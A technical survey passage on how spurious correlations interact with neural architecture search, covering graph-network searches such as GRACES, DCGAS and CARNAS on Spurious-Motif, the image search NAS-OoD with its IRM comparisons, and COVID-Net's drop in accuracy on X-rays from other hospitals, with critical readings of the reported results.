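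To test the idea with ordinary training, Li and colleagues created inputs with ten patches and two cues that each predicted the label perfectly. One was a value at a fixed position, which suits a fully connected network. The other was a pattern in a randomly chosen patch, which suits a convolutional network because such a network applies the same filter to every patch. They then ran two tests, each making a different cue misleading, and each network failed completely on one of them. They conclude that each network had learned the cue that suited its structure, although their description seems to swap the two tests.

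When both cues were imperfect but about equally reliable, the fully connected network still learned the cue that suited its architecture, even though using both could have improved its accuracy. When the cues differed greatly in reliability, the network still began with the one that suited its architecture, but this sometimes changed with longer training.

Li and colleagues also use the theory to explain why an ordinary vision transformer did better than ResNet-50 on several collections of photographs, drawings and other styles, even when ResNet-50 was specially trained to handle such shifts. They argue that attention suits shape, which stays the same across styles, while convolution suits texture. However, the 2019 study by Hermann and colleagues found no such advantage for attention, and Burgert and colleagues found that a vision transformer and a well-trained ResNet-50 relied on similar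 information, so the reason for the transformer's better results remains uncertain. Suhail and Sethi also found that vision transformers were the architecture most dependent on a positional cue, so neither design is safer against every kind of cue.

### Separating the architecture from the weights

One could object that a spurious cue is stored in the weights, not in the architecture. An untrained network has not learned to associate cows with grass, whatever its design. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Konstantinov and colleagues (2025) compared layers trained with and without a shortcut and found the shortcut's effects throughout the network. Early layers mostly contributed by encoding the spurious cue, and later layers by losing information about the core feature.

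The way training adjusts the weights also affects which cue a network learns. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a label that depends on how two inputs combine, so that neither is informative alone. It proves that a number of examples normally large enough to learn this relation is too small when a simpler spurious cue is present.

The cue is stored in the weights, as the objection says, but the architecture affects which weights training finds. Teney and colleagues showed in 2024 that the starting weights alone don't explain an architecture's preference for simple functions. They took an architecture with this preference and started training from weights that computed a complex function, but training did not lead to a complex solution. An architecture that makes the cue easy to learn can therefore lead a search winner to learn it again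 when engineers retrain the network on the same biased data.

To separate the two effects, engineers can retrain the winner and its rivals from scratch on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. For example, they could place the same animals on randomly chosen backgrounds. All the networks should have the same training settings and several random seeds, and the rivals should include random architectures from the same search space. The engineers then compare the results with those from training on the biased data. In this invented example, all the accuracies come from test images without the correlation:

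| Training data | Search winner | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| With the spurious correlation | 60% | 80% |
| Without it, first possible outcome | 88% | 88% |
| Without it, second possible outcome | 78% | 88% |

In the first outcome, both architectures can learn the core feature equally well. The winner's 20-point deficit appears only when the cue is available, so its design makes the cue easier to learn. Better training data solve this problem without a new search. In the second outcome, half of the deficit remains without the cue, so the winner is also worse at learning the core feature and the engineers should choose another architecture. If both networks had scored 60% with the correlation and 88% without it, the cue would have damaged their weights equally and the choice between them would not have mattered.

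The two training sets should be the same size and equally difficult in other respects. Deleting the images that contain the cue would leave fewer examples, which could hurt large networks more than small ones.

The Delft thesis includes part of this test. LeNet reached about 94% when Hidayat trained it on digits without backgrounds, so it could learn the core feature. Hidayat reports no such control for the two larger networks. Retraining all three on digits with randomly assigned backgrounds would show how much of the larger networks' poor performance came from the background cue and how much from difficulty learning the digits with those training settings.

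## Graph networks searched on data with a planted spurious correlation

Researchers have run architecture searches for graph networks on data in which they planted a spurious cue. They know which part of each input determines the label and which part is only correlated with it, and they can set the strength of that correlation.

### The Spurious-Motif dataset

Each graph in the Spurious-Motif dataset is a set of linked points that joins a small shape, the motif, to a usually larger one, the base. The motif is a cycle, a house or a crane, and it alone determines the label. The base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel. In *Graph Neural Architecture Search Under Distribution Shifts*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used 18,000 of these graphs, with 26 points and 36 links on average. They used half for training, a sixth for validation and a third for testing.

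Number the motifs $C = 0, 1, 2$ and the bases $S = 0, 1, 2$ in the order above. In the training graphs, the base depends on the motif:

$$P(S) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } S = C \\ \tfrac{1-b}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $b = 0.9$, 90% of cycles come with a tree, 5% with a ladder and 5% with a wheel. In the test graphs, each motif is equally likely to come with any base.

A classifier that uses only the base to predict the motif that usually goes with it is right whenever $S = C$, so its accuracy is $b$ on the training data and one third on the test data. A classifier that identifies the motif perfectly scores 100% on both.

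Even in the biased data, the motif predicts the label better than the base does. This makes the dataset easier for a search than the cow and camel example, where the background predicted the label better than the animal's shape did. If the validation graphs had the same bias as the training graphs, a search would select a base-reading network only over networks that had learned the motif imperfectly. For example, a network that recognises 85% of motifs would be less accurate than a base-reading network at $b$ = 0.9 but more accurate at $b$ = 0.8. On the test graphs, its accuracy would be 85% in both cases, compared with 33% for the base-reading network.

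The base may still be easier to learn because of its size. In all the searches described below, the network ends by averaging over every point in the graph. If the base has 20 of the 26 points, it has 77% of the weight in that average.

### A different architecture for each graph

Most searches return one architecture for a whole dataset. Qin and colleagues argue that a single architecture may overfit the training distribution, and their system, GRACES, gives each graph its own. Each layer can use six operations. Five (GCN, GAT, GIN, SAGE and GraphConv) combine information from neighbouring nodes in different ways, and the sixth, an MLP, ignores the links between nodes.

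An encoder first turns the graph into a list of numbers, $h$. Each operation $o$ in layer $k$ has a learned list of the same length, $q_o^k$, and its share in that layer is

$$\alpha_o^k = \frac{\exp(q_o^k \cdot h)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(q_{o'}^k \cdot h)}$$

where GRACES first scales every $q$ to length 1. DARTS turns its numbers into shares by the same rule, but it learns one set of numbers for all inputs, while GRACES computes a new set from each graph. To make $h$ describe the graph's structure, the encoder also learns to predict what fraction of the points have exactly one link, two links and so on.

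GRACES never rounds the mixture to single operations or retrains the result from scratch, because a test graph may receive an architecture that no training graph had. At $b$ = 0.9, GRACES had a test accuracy of 50.9%. Accuracy fell to 40.8% when Qin and colleagues forced it to choose one operation per layer, and to 43.1% when it mixed the operations in equal shares for every graph. They compare the system to an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks, and to attention. The "architecture" is therefore closer to a layer of a large trained network than to the fixed design that a conventional search produces for retraining.

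DCGAS, a 2024 successor, keeps the customised mixtures and changes the training data. In *Data-Augmented Curriculum Graph Neural Architecture Search under Distribution Shifts*, Yao, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which builds a new graph by gradually removing noise, to produce graphs similar to a given training graph. DCGAS also gives more weight in training to graphs whose loss varies widely between architectures or differs from the loss on similar generated graphs.

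The two additions together raised accuracy by 15.2 points at $b$ = 0.7, 13.7 at 0.8 and 6.5 at 0.9. The gain may be smaller at 0.9 partly because a generator trained on biased graphs reproduces their bias, so most of the new trees also come with cycles.

### The causal account of CARNAS

In *Causal-Aware Graph Neural Architecture Search Under Distribution Shifts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim that searches can link architectures to the wrong part of a graph. If one architecture is best for recognising cycles and another for houses, and most trees in the training data come with cycles, a system like GRACES could learn to give every graph with a tree the architecture that suits cycles. In the test data, two thirds of the trees come with a house or a crane, and those graphs would get an unsuitable architecture.

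A conventional search fixes the architecture before deployment, so a spurious cue can affect the choice only until then. If the method chooses an architecture for each graph, the cue can also affect the choice for every new input after deployment.

Li and colleagues assume that one part of each graph, the causal subgraph, determines the best architecture by itself. Their system, CARNAS, tries to find that part and to base the architecture on it:

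1. **Split the graph.** An encoder describes the points, and a small network uses the description to score every link. The highest-scoring links form the supposed causal part, and the others form the non-causal part. The researchers set the percentage to keep.
2. **Predict the label from the causal part.** A second encoder turns the two parts into lists of numbers, $H_c$ and $H_s$. A classifier then predicts the label from $H_c$ alone, and its error is the loss $\mathcal{L}_{cpred}$.
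3. **Swap the non-causal part.** CARNAS mixes $H_c$ with the non-causal parts of other graphs in the same training batch. Mixture $j$ is $H_{v,j} = (1-\mu)H_c + \mu H_{s,j}$. For Spurious-Motif, μ is 0.26, so 26% of each mixture comes from a non-causal part.
4. **Compute the architectures.** The shares computed from $H_c$ give the architecture that CARNAS uses for the graph. The shares computed from each $H_{v,j}$ give the architecture it would have used after that swap.
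5. **Penalise changes.** If the swaps change the shares, the loss increases.

The penalty in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{arch} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{o} \operatorname{Var}_j\left[\alpha_o^k(H_{v,ij})\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of training graphs, $i$ is one of these graphs and $\operatorname{Var}_j$ is the variance over its swaps. Take one layer with two operations and three swaps. If the first operation's share is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 after the three swaps, the second's is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each has a variance of 0.06, so the penalty is 0.12. If the shares stay at 0.6 and 0.4 throughout, the penalty is zero.

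The complete loss is

$$\sigma \mathcal{L}_{pred} + (1-\sigma)\left(\mathcal{L}_{cpred} + \theta_1 \mathcal{L}_{arch} + \theta_2 \mathcal{L}_{op}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ is the error of the final prediction, and $\mathcal{L}_{op}$ keeps the operations' learned lists from becoming alike. The researchers choose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Because σ rises from 0.1 to about 0.7 during training, CARNAS concentrates on splitting the graphs at first and on the final prediction later.

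A low architecture penalty doesn't prove that the system has found the motif, because a system that gave every graph the same architecture would have no penalty. The final network also receives the whole graph, including the part that CARNAS marks as non-causal, so its weights could still learn to use the base.

Li and colleagues support the method with two theorems, but both assume that a causal subgraph exists and that the rest of the graph adds no information about the best architecture. Whether real graphs divide this way is an empirical question. The quantities in the theorems are also hard to optimise directly, so CARNAS uses the losses above as substitutes.

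### Results on Spurious-Motif

The table gives average test accuracy ± standard deviation over ten runs. GNAS searches by reinforcement learning, and PAS is a search method for classifying graphs. The MLP is a fixed network.

| Method | $b$ = 0.7 | $b$ = 0.8 | $b$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 48.3 ± 1.3% | 46.7 ± 3.5% | 46.4 ± 2.3% |
| Random search | 45.9 ± 4.3% | 51.7 ± 5.4% | 45.9 ± 5.1% |
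| DARTS | 50.6 ± 8.9% | 45.4 ± 7.7% | 44.4 ± 4.4% |
| GNAS | 55.2 ± 18.6% | 51.6 ± 19.2% | 37.6 ± 5.4% |
| PAS | 52.2 ± 4.4% | 43.1 ± 6.0% | 39.8 ± 1.7% |
| GRACES | 65.7 ± 17.5% | 59.6 ± 17.4% | 50.9 ± 8.1% |
| DCGAS | 87.7 ± 6.1% | 75.5 ± 17.4% | 61.4 ± 16.3% |
| CARNAS | 94.4 ± 4.6% | 88.0 ± 13.8% | 87.2 ± 11.9% |

CARNAS did best at all three strengths. It led DCGAS by 25.7 points at $b$ = 0.9, about four standard errors. At $b$ = 0.8 it led by 12.6 points, but this was less than two standard errors because both systems varied widely between runs. CARNAS's standard deviation was 12 to 14 points at the two higher strengths, so a single run could turn out much worse than the average.

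The conventional searches seem to fit the argument that searching harder can do harm. At $b$ = 0.7, DARTS, GNAS and PAS all had higher averages than random search, although only PAS's lead was large compared with the noise. At $b$ = 0.9, all three had lower averages than random search. GNAS trailed by 8.3 points and PAS by 6.1, both more than three standard errors, while DARTS trailed by too little to distinguish from noise.

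There are other explanations, however. Random search also selects by score, so it isn't a baseline without selection. Its accuracy rose by almost 6 points between $b$ = 0.7 and 0.8, even though a stronger spurious correlation should have made the task harder. Fixed networks also do badly without any search. GCN scored 39.1% at $b$ = 0.9, about the same as PAS. The best hand-designed network at that strength was the MLP, which ignores the links between points.

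In *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) saw the same kind of failure with fixed architectures. In their task, a network has to tell houses from cycles, but most houses in the training data come with a hexagon. Accuracy dropped sharply as this correlation became stronger. Low test accuracy in a searched network therefore shows that the network handles the shift badly, but not that the search made the problem worse.

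The papers on GRACES, DCGAS and CARNAS also report the same figures for the older methods, to two decimal places. The later papers appear to have reused the 2022 results, so the evidence that DARTS, GNAS and PAS perform poorly probably comes from one set of experiments.

### The missing in-distribution accuracy

Each network's accuracy on new graphs with the training bias would help show whether it relied on the base or generally failed to learn. A network that scores 44% on the test graphs has probably learned the base if it scores 92% on these new graphs, but has learned little of anything if it scores 44% there too. Li and colleagues don't report this accuracy for any method. They plot validation accuracy during training only for CARNAS, and Qin and colleagues plot it for GRACES and its encoder.

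Even these curves may not measure in-distribution accuracy. Li and colleagues write that they introduced the bias "solely on the training set", which implies that the base carries no information about the label in the validation graphs. If so, validation accuracy on Spurious-Motif is already measured under a distribution shift, and a search guided by it would tend to reject networks that rely on the base.

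Li and colleagues state that they ran the CARNAS search without a validation set. The system learns its weights and its rule for choosing architectures together, from the training graphs. The experiment therefore can't test the central step of the five-premise argument, in which a high validation score leads the search to pick a network that relies on the cue. It does test whether a system that adapts its architecture to each graph can learn to perform well despite a planted cue, and on average CARNAS did.

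Tuning may be an exception. Li and colleagues tuned four sensitive settings separately for each dataset, including the share of links to keep, but don't specify which data they used to do it. If they used unbiased validation graphs, CARNAS indirectly benefited from data in which the cue didn't predict the label. Li and colleagues also concede that a tuned DCGAS can sometimes beat an untuned CARNAS.

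### Where the gain comes from

When Li and colleagues removed the architecture penalty, accuracy fell at all three strengths, but CARNAS still beat every other method. Much of the gain must therefore come from something other than the penalty, which is the component most closely tied to the causal claim about architectures. The obvious candidate is the loss that trains the causal part to predict the label, since removing it also lowered accuracy. A further experiment could combine this loss and the splitting step with one fixed architecture. If accuracy stayed high, choosing an architecture for each graph would have contributed little.

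The chosen settings also make it doubtful that CARNAS isolates the motif. On Spurious-Motif, it keeps 85% of the links as "causal", although the base is usually the larger part of the graph. Where the base has half of the links, at least 41% of the links it keeps must belong to the base. On the molecule datasets, it keeps only 40% to 49% of the links.

Qin and colleagues give almost the opposite explanation for the success of GRACES. They found that graphs with different *bases* received different architectures. For example, graphs with a tree base often got GAT and the MLP in the third layer, while the others rarely did. They suggest this helps because each architecture then handles graphs with only one kind of base and can't use the base to tell them apart.

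This can only be part of the explanation, because the groups remain unbalanced. If all motifs are equally common and $b$ is 0.9, 90% of the trees in training come with cycles. The architecture for trees can therefore reach 90% accuracy by always predicting "cycle".

Li and colleagues cite the GRACES finding to support their assumption that the motif determines the best architecture. In their own case study, CARNAS favoured different operations for different motifs, such as SAGE, GCN and GAT in successive layers for cycles, and GIN, MLP and GCN for houses. GRACES therefore groups graphs by the spurious part and CARNAS by the core part, yet both beat the conventional searches. The trained systems do have these preferences, but that doesn't establish that either grouping caused the higher accuracy.

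CARNAS also depends on a favourable property of the dataset. No label marks the motif as the core feature, so CARNAS has to infer this from the training data, where the motif predicts every label and the base predicts only a share $b$ of them. In the cow and camel example, the same loss would tend to mark the background as causal. Chen and colleagues explicitly make a related assumption for their own method, that among graphs with the same label, the core part varies no more than the spurious part.

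### The molecule results

Both groups of researchers also tested their systems on real molecules from the HIV, BACE and SIDER datasets. HIV records whether a compound stops the virus from replicating, BACE records whether it inhibits the enzyme BACE-1, and SIDER records which of 27 groups of side effects a drug has. The training and test molecules have different structural frameworks, so the data distribution shifts between them, but nobody planted a spurious cue.

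The score is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. A random ranking scores 50%.

| Method | HIV | SIDER | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 74.0 ± 1.8% | 60.6 ± 1.4% | 76.7 ± 1.8% |
| GRACES | 77.3 ± 1.0% | 61.9 ± 2.6% | 79.5 ± 3.0% |
| DCGAS | 78.0 ± 0.7% | 63.5 ± 1.4% | 81.3 ± 1.9% |
| CARNAS | 78.3 ± 0.6% | 83.4 ± 0.6% | 81.7 ± 2.9% |

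CARNAS leads DCGAS by less than half a point on HIV and BACE, which is within the noise, but by 19.9 points on SIDER. Li and colleagues list SIDER results for 22 other methods, including a dozen designed for distribution shifts, and all 22 score between 54.6% and 63.5%.

They don't explain the jump. They report only that removing the architecture penalty lowered the SIDER score slightly and removing $\mathcal{L}_{cpred}$ lowered it a lot. When they added 11 more methods to their comparison, they repeated the 83.4% figure without a correction.

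One possible cause, though this is conjecture, is how the score combines the 27 side-effect groups. The usual procedure is to compute ROC-AUC for each group and average the results. Pooling all the predictions first can give a much higher number. Suppose 90% of drugs have one side effect and 10% have another, and a model gives every drug a score of 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Because every drug gets the same scores, the ROC-AUC is 50% for each side effect. Pooling the predictions raises it to 90%, because most positives come from the common side effect and most negatives from the rare one. Rerunning the evaluation code with both procedures would show whether this happened. Until someone reproduces the 83.4%, it is poor evidence for the causal account.

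### Later work

In *NodeNAS*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) choose architectures for individual nodes instead of whole graphs. They argue that earlier graph searches rely on large amounts of training data and perform poorly with only one or a few training graphs.

Future searches could also use harder tests than Spurious-Motif, which has a single planted cue. Chen and colleagues built tests in which the shape attached to the motif, the colour of the points and the size of the graph can all be correlated with the label.

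Other recent work addresses different problems. *CARL* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar separation of causal and non-causal features to performance predictors, which estimate an untrained architecture's accuracy from examples of trained ones. Here the spurious correlation is between a detail of the architecture and its measured accuracy, so a predictor can misjudge candidates even when the images or graphs contain no misleading cue. *DA-DFGAS* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for graph networks across several organisations that can't share their data. Their data may differ in distribution, but researchers can't tell whether a search in that setting has favoured a spurious cue unless they know which part of each graph determines the label.

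## Image networks searched for new backgrounds, styles and devices

Photo datasets rarely record which cues will fail later, so researchers can't track a cue in them as they can in artificial graphs. A search for image networks that must work in new settings needs another source of shifted validation data. In Bai and colleagues' NAS-OoD, a second network generates these data during the search.

### How NAS-OoD makes its validation images

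The second network, the generator, redraws a training image in the manner of a chosen environment. If the training data come from $K$ environments, the generator can redraw an image for any of these or for a new one, number $K+1$. It has no examples of the new environment. Instead, it learns to make changes that cause errors. The full objective is

$$\min_{\alpha} \max_{G} \ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha, G(x, \tilde{k})) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \operatorname{argmin}_{w} \ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(w, \alpha, x)$$

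Here $x$ is a training image, $\tilde{k}$ is the index of the new environment and $G(x, \tilde{k})$ is the redrawn image. As in DARTS, α sets the share of each operation in the supernet. The maximisation finds the redrawing that raises the loss most, and the minimisation finds the architecture with the lowest loss in that worst case.

An exact solution would require retraining the weights after every small change to α, so the program takes small steps in turn, as DARTS does. For each batch of images, it does the following:

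1. It adjusts the generator to keep the redrawn images faithful to the originals.
2. It adjusts the supernet's weights to lower the training loss on the original images.
3. It adjusts the generator to raise the supernet's validation loss on the redrawn images.
4. It adjusts α to lower that same validation loss.

With step size μ and generator weights $\theta_G$, the last three steps are

$$w \leftarrow w - \mu \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}, \qquad \theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \mu \nabla_{\theta_G} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}, \qquad \alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \mu \nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}$$

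The plus sign makes the generator work against the search. The supernet's weights are never trained directly on the redrawn images, so the images affect the result through the architecture.

Without the first step, the generator could raise the loss by turning every image into static. Two losses discourage this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cycle}} = \lVert G(G(x, \tilde{k}), k) - x \rVert_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(Y(G(x, \tilde{k})),\, y\big)$$

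For the cycle loss, the generator redraws an image for the new environment, then redraws the result for the original environment, $k$. The loss sums the pixel differences between the final image and the original. For the second loss, a small classifier $Y$, trained beforehand on the training images, predicts the class of the redrawn image. The cross-entropy, CE, is high if $Y$ gives the correct class $y$ a low probability.

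The cow and camel example shows what the generator can achieve and how it can fail. Architecture A uses the animal's shape and B uses the background. The error rates are invented:

| Change to the images | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 5% |
| Random backgrounds | 15% | 50% |
| Blurred animals | 50% | 5% |

If the generator can change only backgrounds, A's worst error is 15% and B's is 50%, so the search correctly chooses A. If it can only blur animals, A's worst error is 50% and B's is 5%, so the search chooses B.

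The classifier $Y$ is supposed to allow the first change and prevent the second, but it was trained on the same biased pictures. If it recognises cows by the grass, it will penalise the generator for replacing grass with sand but not for blurring the cow, so the second loss could preserve the spurious cue. Bai and colleagues show redrawn images that differ from the originals in background, texture and colour, so the generator changed at least some likely cues. However, the researchers did not test whether $Y$ relied on any of those cues.

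### Results on new backgrounds

NICO contains photographs of ten kinds of animal and nine kinds of vehicle in different contexts, such as water, snow or grass. The contexts in the test images differ from those in the training images. The table gives average test accuracy over animals and vehicles. SNAS and ISTA-NAS are gradient-based searches like DARTS. SNAS learns a probability distribution over operations, and ISTA-NAS keeps the number of active connections small throughout the search. The last two columns give results with added training penalties, called IRM and REx.

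| Network | No penalty | With IRM | With REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, fixed design | 75.2% | 60.6% | 70.3% |
| Random architectures | 78.7% | – | – |
| DARTS | 79.6% | 77.3% | 78.3% |
| SNAS | 83.0% | 79.7% | 71.2% |
| ISTA-NAS | 83.6% | 80.1% | 71.8% |
| NAS-OoD | 85.2% | – | – |

NAS-OoD did best, with about 3.1 million weights to ResNet-18's 11.7 million. It also beat DecAug, a training method that separates an object's features from those of its context. DecAug reached 82.7% with ResNet-18.

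NAS-OoD beat ISTA-NAS by only 1.5 points, and the paper gives no standard deviations. Without the cycle loss, NAS-OoD scored 83.9%, almost the same as ISTA-NAS. The paper also gives two different results for random architectures. Its table has 80.92% for animals and 76.43% for vehicles, an average of 78.7%, while its text has 79.45% and 75.70%, an average of 77.6%. DARTS therefore beat random architectures by either 0.9 or 2.0 points.

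### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, penalises a network if the best way to turn its features into a prediction differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed it in the 2019 paper that also contains the cow and camel example. Their practical version minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \left. \frac{\partial R_e(s f)}{\partial s} \right|_{s=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

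where $R_e(f)$ is the loss of predictor $f$ in environment $e$, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The number $s$ multiplies every prediction. If multiplying all the predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the predictor pays a penalty.

In their numerical example, $X_1$ is the core feature and $X_2$ is the spurious cue. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone gives squared errors of 10 and 20 in the two environments, a total of 30. The slope is zero in both, so there is no penalty. The predictor that is best in the first environment relies mostly on $X_2$, and its errors total only 1.9. Its slope is zero in the first environment but −1.65 in the second, so its penalty is about 2.7λ. Of these two predictors, the one based on $X_1$ has the lower IRM objective when λ is above about 10.

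The penalty requires training data from several environments in which the cue relates differently to the label. If 90% of cows stood on grass in every environment, using the grass would not increase the penalty. In the master's thesis *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, which includes NAS-OoD, Bai (2022) writes that such penalties tend to work when a correlation changes but not when the test images contain new kinds of feature, such as an unfamiliar drawing style. Bai also cites a large comparison in which ordinary training beat most methods designed for new environments.

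On NICO, IRM lowered the accuracy of all three ordinary searches, by 2.4 points for DARTS, 3.3 for SNAS and 3.5 for ISTA-NAS. Bai and colleagues suggest that a search may optimize the ordinary loss without responding to IRM's penalty, so the penalty would not help. But if the penalty had no effect at all on the searches, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

A simpler explanation is that IRM worked badly on these images whatever the architecture. It lowered the fixed ResNet-18's accuracy by 14.6 points, much more than any searched network's. The smaller drops for the searched networks could mean that the penalty only partly affected the searches, but the results for REx are evidence against this as a general rule. REx trains a network to do well on the worst weighted combination of its losses in the training environments. It lowered accuracy by 4.9 points for ResNet-18 and 1.3 for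 DARTS, but by almost 12 points each for SNAS and ISTA-NAS.

The experiment also doesn't separate the penalty's effect on the choice of architecture from its effect on the weights. Researchers could separate the two effects by searching with and without IRM, then training the two resulting architectures with the ordinary loss.

### Does ordinary search overfit the familiar backgrounds?

On the new backgrounds in NICO, DARTS did slightly better than random architectures, and SNAS and ISTA-NAS did better by 4 to 5 points. Bai and colleagues conclude from the DARTS result that ordinary searches can overfit the training distribution. But if these searches had mainly selected networks for relying on familiar backgrounds, they should have done worse than random choice. Selecting by validation score appears to have helped, though perhaps less than it could have.

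All three searches also beat ResNet-18, but this comparison is less informative because the random architectures beat it too. The search space, the smaller networks or the training settings could explain the difference. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, and NAS-OoD with stochastic gradient descent at 0.025. They also ran the rival searches themselves, and the developers of those methods might have obtained better results.

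DARTS may have trailed NAS-OoD for reasons unrelated to backgrounds. Replacing DARTS with SNAS or ISTA-NAS, neither of which uses redrawn images, closed most of the gap. DARTS can also rank candidates badly when the data don't shift, as the experiments on skip connections showed.

EfficientNet-B0, found by an earlier search for ImageNet, averaged 80.6% on NICO. Bai and colleagues attribute its lower score to the same kind of overfitting. But that search used a different image collection, so the design could not have been selected for cues found only in NICO.

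As with the graph searches, accuracy on new images with the familiar backgrounds would be a better test, but Bai and colleagues don't report it. On CIFAR-10, where the distribution does not shift, NAS-OoD reached 95.3%, compared with 97.2% for DARTS in its original paper. The search may therefore have traded some ordinary accuracy for robustness, although the two papers used different training settings.

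*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) provides a benchmark with results for 3,000 vision transformers, which allows broader comparisons. The benchmark also supports the first exploration of training-free search, which scores designs without training them, for out-of-distribution generalization.

### New styles and fingerprint sensors

PACS contains images of the same seven classes in four styles, from photographs to sketches. Bai and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, running a separate search for each test style. NAS-OoD averaged 84.2% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and 82.8% for the best specialised training method. The paper's text and an appendix give the NAS-OoD average as 83.9%, because the appendix has lower scores for paintings and photographs.

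Pretraining mattered far more than the choice of architecture. When Bai and colleagues trained everything from scratch, NAS-OoD averaged 53.8% and ResNet-18 averaged 42.6%. The PACS tables include architecture search combined with IRM (78.9%) and with REx (81.6%), but no random architectures and no ordinary search without a penalty, so the results don't show how much the generator contributed.

The third test used fingerprints from sensors on three brands of phone. The network had to work with a sensor absent from the training data. NAS-OoD averaged 98.8% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 95.8% for the best rival. Its error rate of 1.2% was about 70% lower than the best rival's 4.2%.

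All 27 fingerprint scores for the rival methods are multiples of 1/96, such as 90/96 = 93.75%. This suggests that each rival was tested once on 96 images, which was also the batch size, although the paper describes the scores as averages over three runs. None of the three NAS-OoD scores is a multiple of 1/96, so Bai and colleagues may have tested it on a different number of images. An accuracy of 95% measured on 96 images has a standard error of about 2.2 points. NAS-OoD's advantage could still be real, but the reported reduction in errors is less certain than it looks.

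### Moving an architecture to another dataset

Bai and colleagues also took architectures found on PACS and NICO, fine-tuned them on fingerprints and compared them with the one found on fingerprints:

| Where the search ran | Average fingerprint accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 98.8% |
| PACS, four searches | 97.7% to 98.4% |
| NICO animals | 94.4% |
| NICO vehicles | 90.7% |
| No search (ResNet-18) | 93.1% |

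The architecture found by searching on NICO vehicles did worse than the ordinary ResNet-18, even though the search was meant to find designs that withstand shifts. A design that works well on new backgrounds may still do poorly on images from a new sensor.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the animal architecture beat the vehicle one because it was larger, with 3.25 million weights against 3.00 million. But size can't explain all the results in the table. The PACS architecture for photographs scored 4 points higher than the animal one with fewer weights, 3.15 million, and the networks from the fingerprint search were the smallest, at about 2.3 million.

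Different starting weights may also explain part of the PACS networks' advantage. Fine-tuning normally starts from learned weights, and the PACS experiments used pretraining on ImageNet, so the PACS networks may have kept those weights. Retraining all the designs from scratch on fingerprints would show how much of the advantage comes from architecture.

The searched architectures contain more convolutions with large kernels and more skip connections than random ones. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger receptive fields help networks learn shapes instead of textures and colours, but they don't test what the networks relied on, and they compare the designs only with random ones. Gradient-based searches can favour skip connections even without a shift, so a comparison with architectures from DARTS is needed to show which features come from the generator.

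### COVID-Net in other hospitals

Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) used an automated process to design part of COVID-Net, a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They first built a prototype on established principles. A program called generative synthesis then explored changes to it, looking for a design that would find at least 80% of COVID-19 cases and be right in at least 80% of the cases it labelled COVID-19. The resulting network included a building block that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had published before.

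Wang and colleagues assembled the COVIDx dataset from five public collections. Only 358 of its 13,975 images showed COVID-19. COVID-Net scored 93.3% on the test images, compared with 90.6% for the hand-designed ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues described COVID-Net as far from ready for clinical use, so the tests at other hospitals are trials of the network, not evidence of failures in patient care.

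The search could easily meet its targets with a network that recognised where an X-ray came from instead of detecting the disease. Nearly all the images of healthy lungs and other pneumonia came from one older collection, while the COVID-19 images came from new ones. Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) found in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* that one collection had disk-shaped markers on its COVID-19 images, and that nearly all the children's X-rays came from patients with other kinds of pneumonia.

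Harkness and colleagues retrained COVID-Net and two other published networks on a later, balanced version of COVIDx. They then tested them on X-rays from other public collections and from a hospital in Leeds. The networks had to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia:

| Network | COVIDx | Other public collections | Leeds hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |
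| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |

In the Leeds sample, 611 of 1,369 X-rays came from patients with COVID-19. Labelling every image as COVID-19 would have scored 45%, slightly better than COVID-Net.

Spurious cues probably don't account for the whole fall. In the new data, patients without pneumonia could have other lung diseases, which made the task harder. The labels in COVIDx were also poor. Of the 4,305 images from one source that COVIDx labeled as pneumonia, only 264 originally had that label.

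Two other groups found similar failures. One of them, Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues (2020), tested COVID-Net in *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning*. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on the collection that supplied its training data to 0.55 on X-rays from a hospital in Turin. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. The 0.85 figure comes from only 15 images. The balanced accuracy of two standard networks fell to 0.56 and 0.53. Although the Turin scores were similar, COVID-Net labelled almost every patient there negative and the standard networks labelled almost everyone positive.

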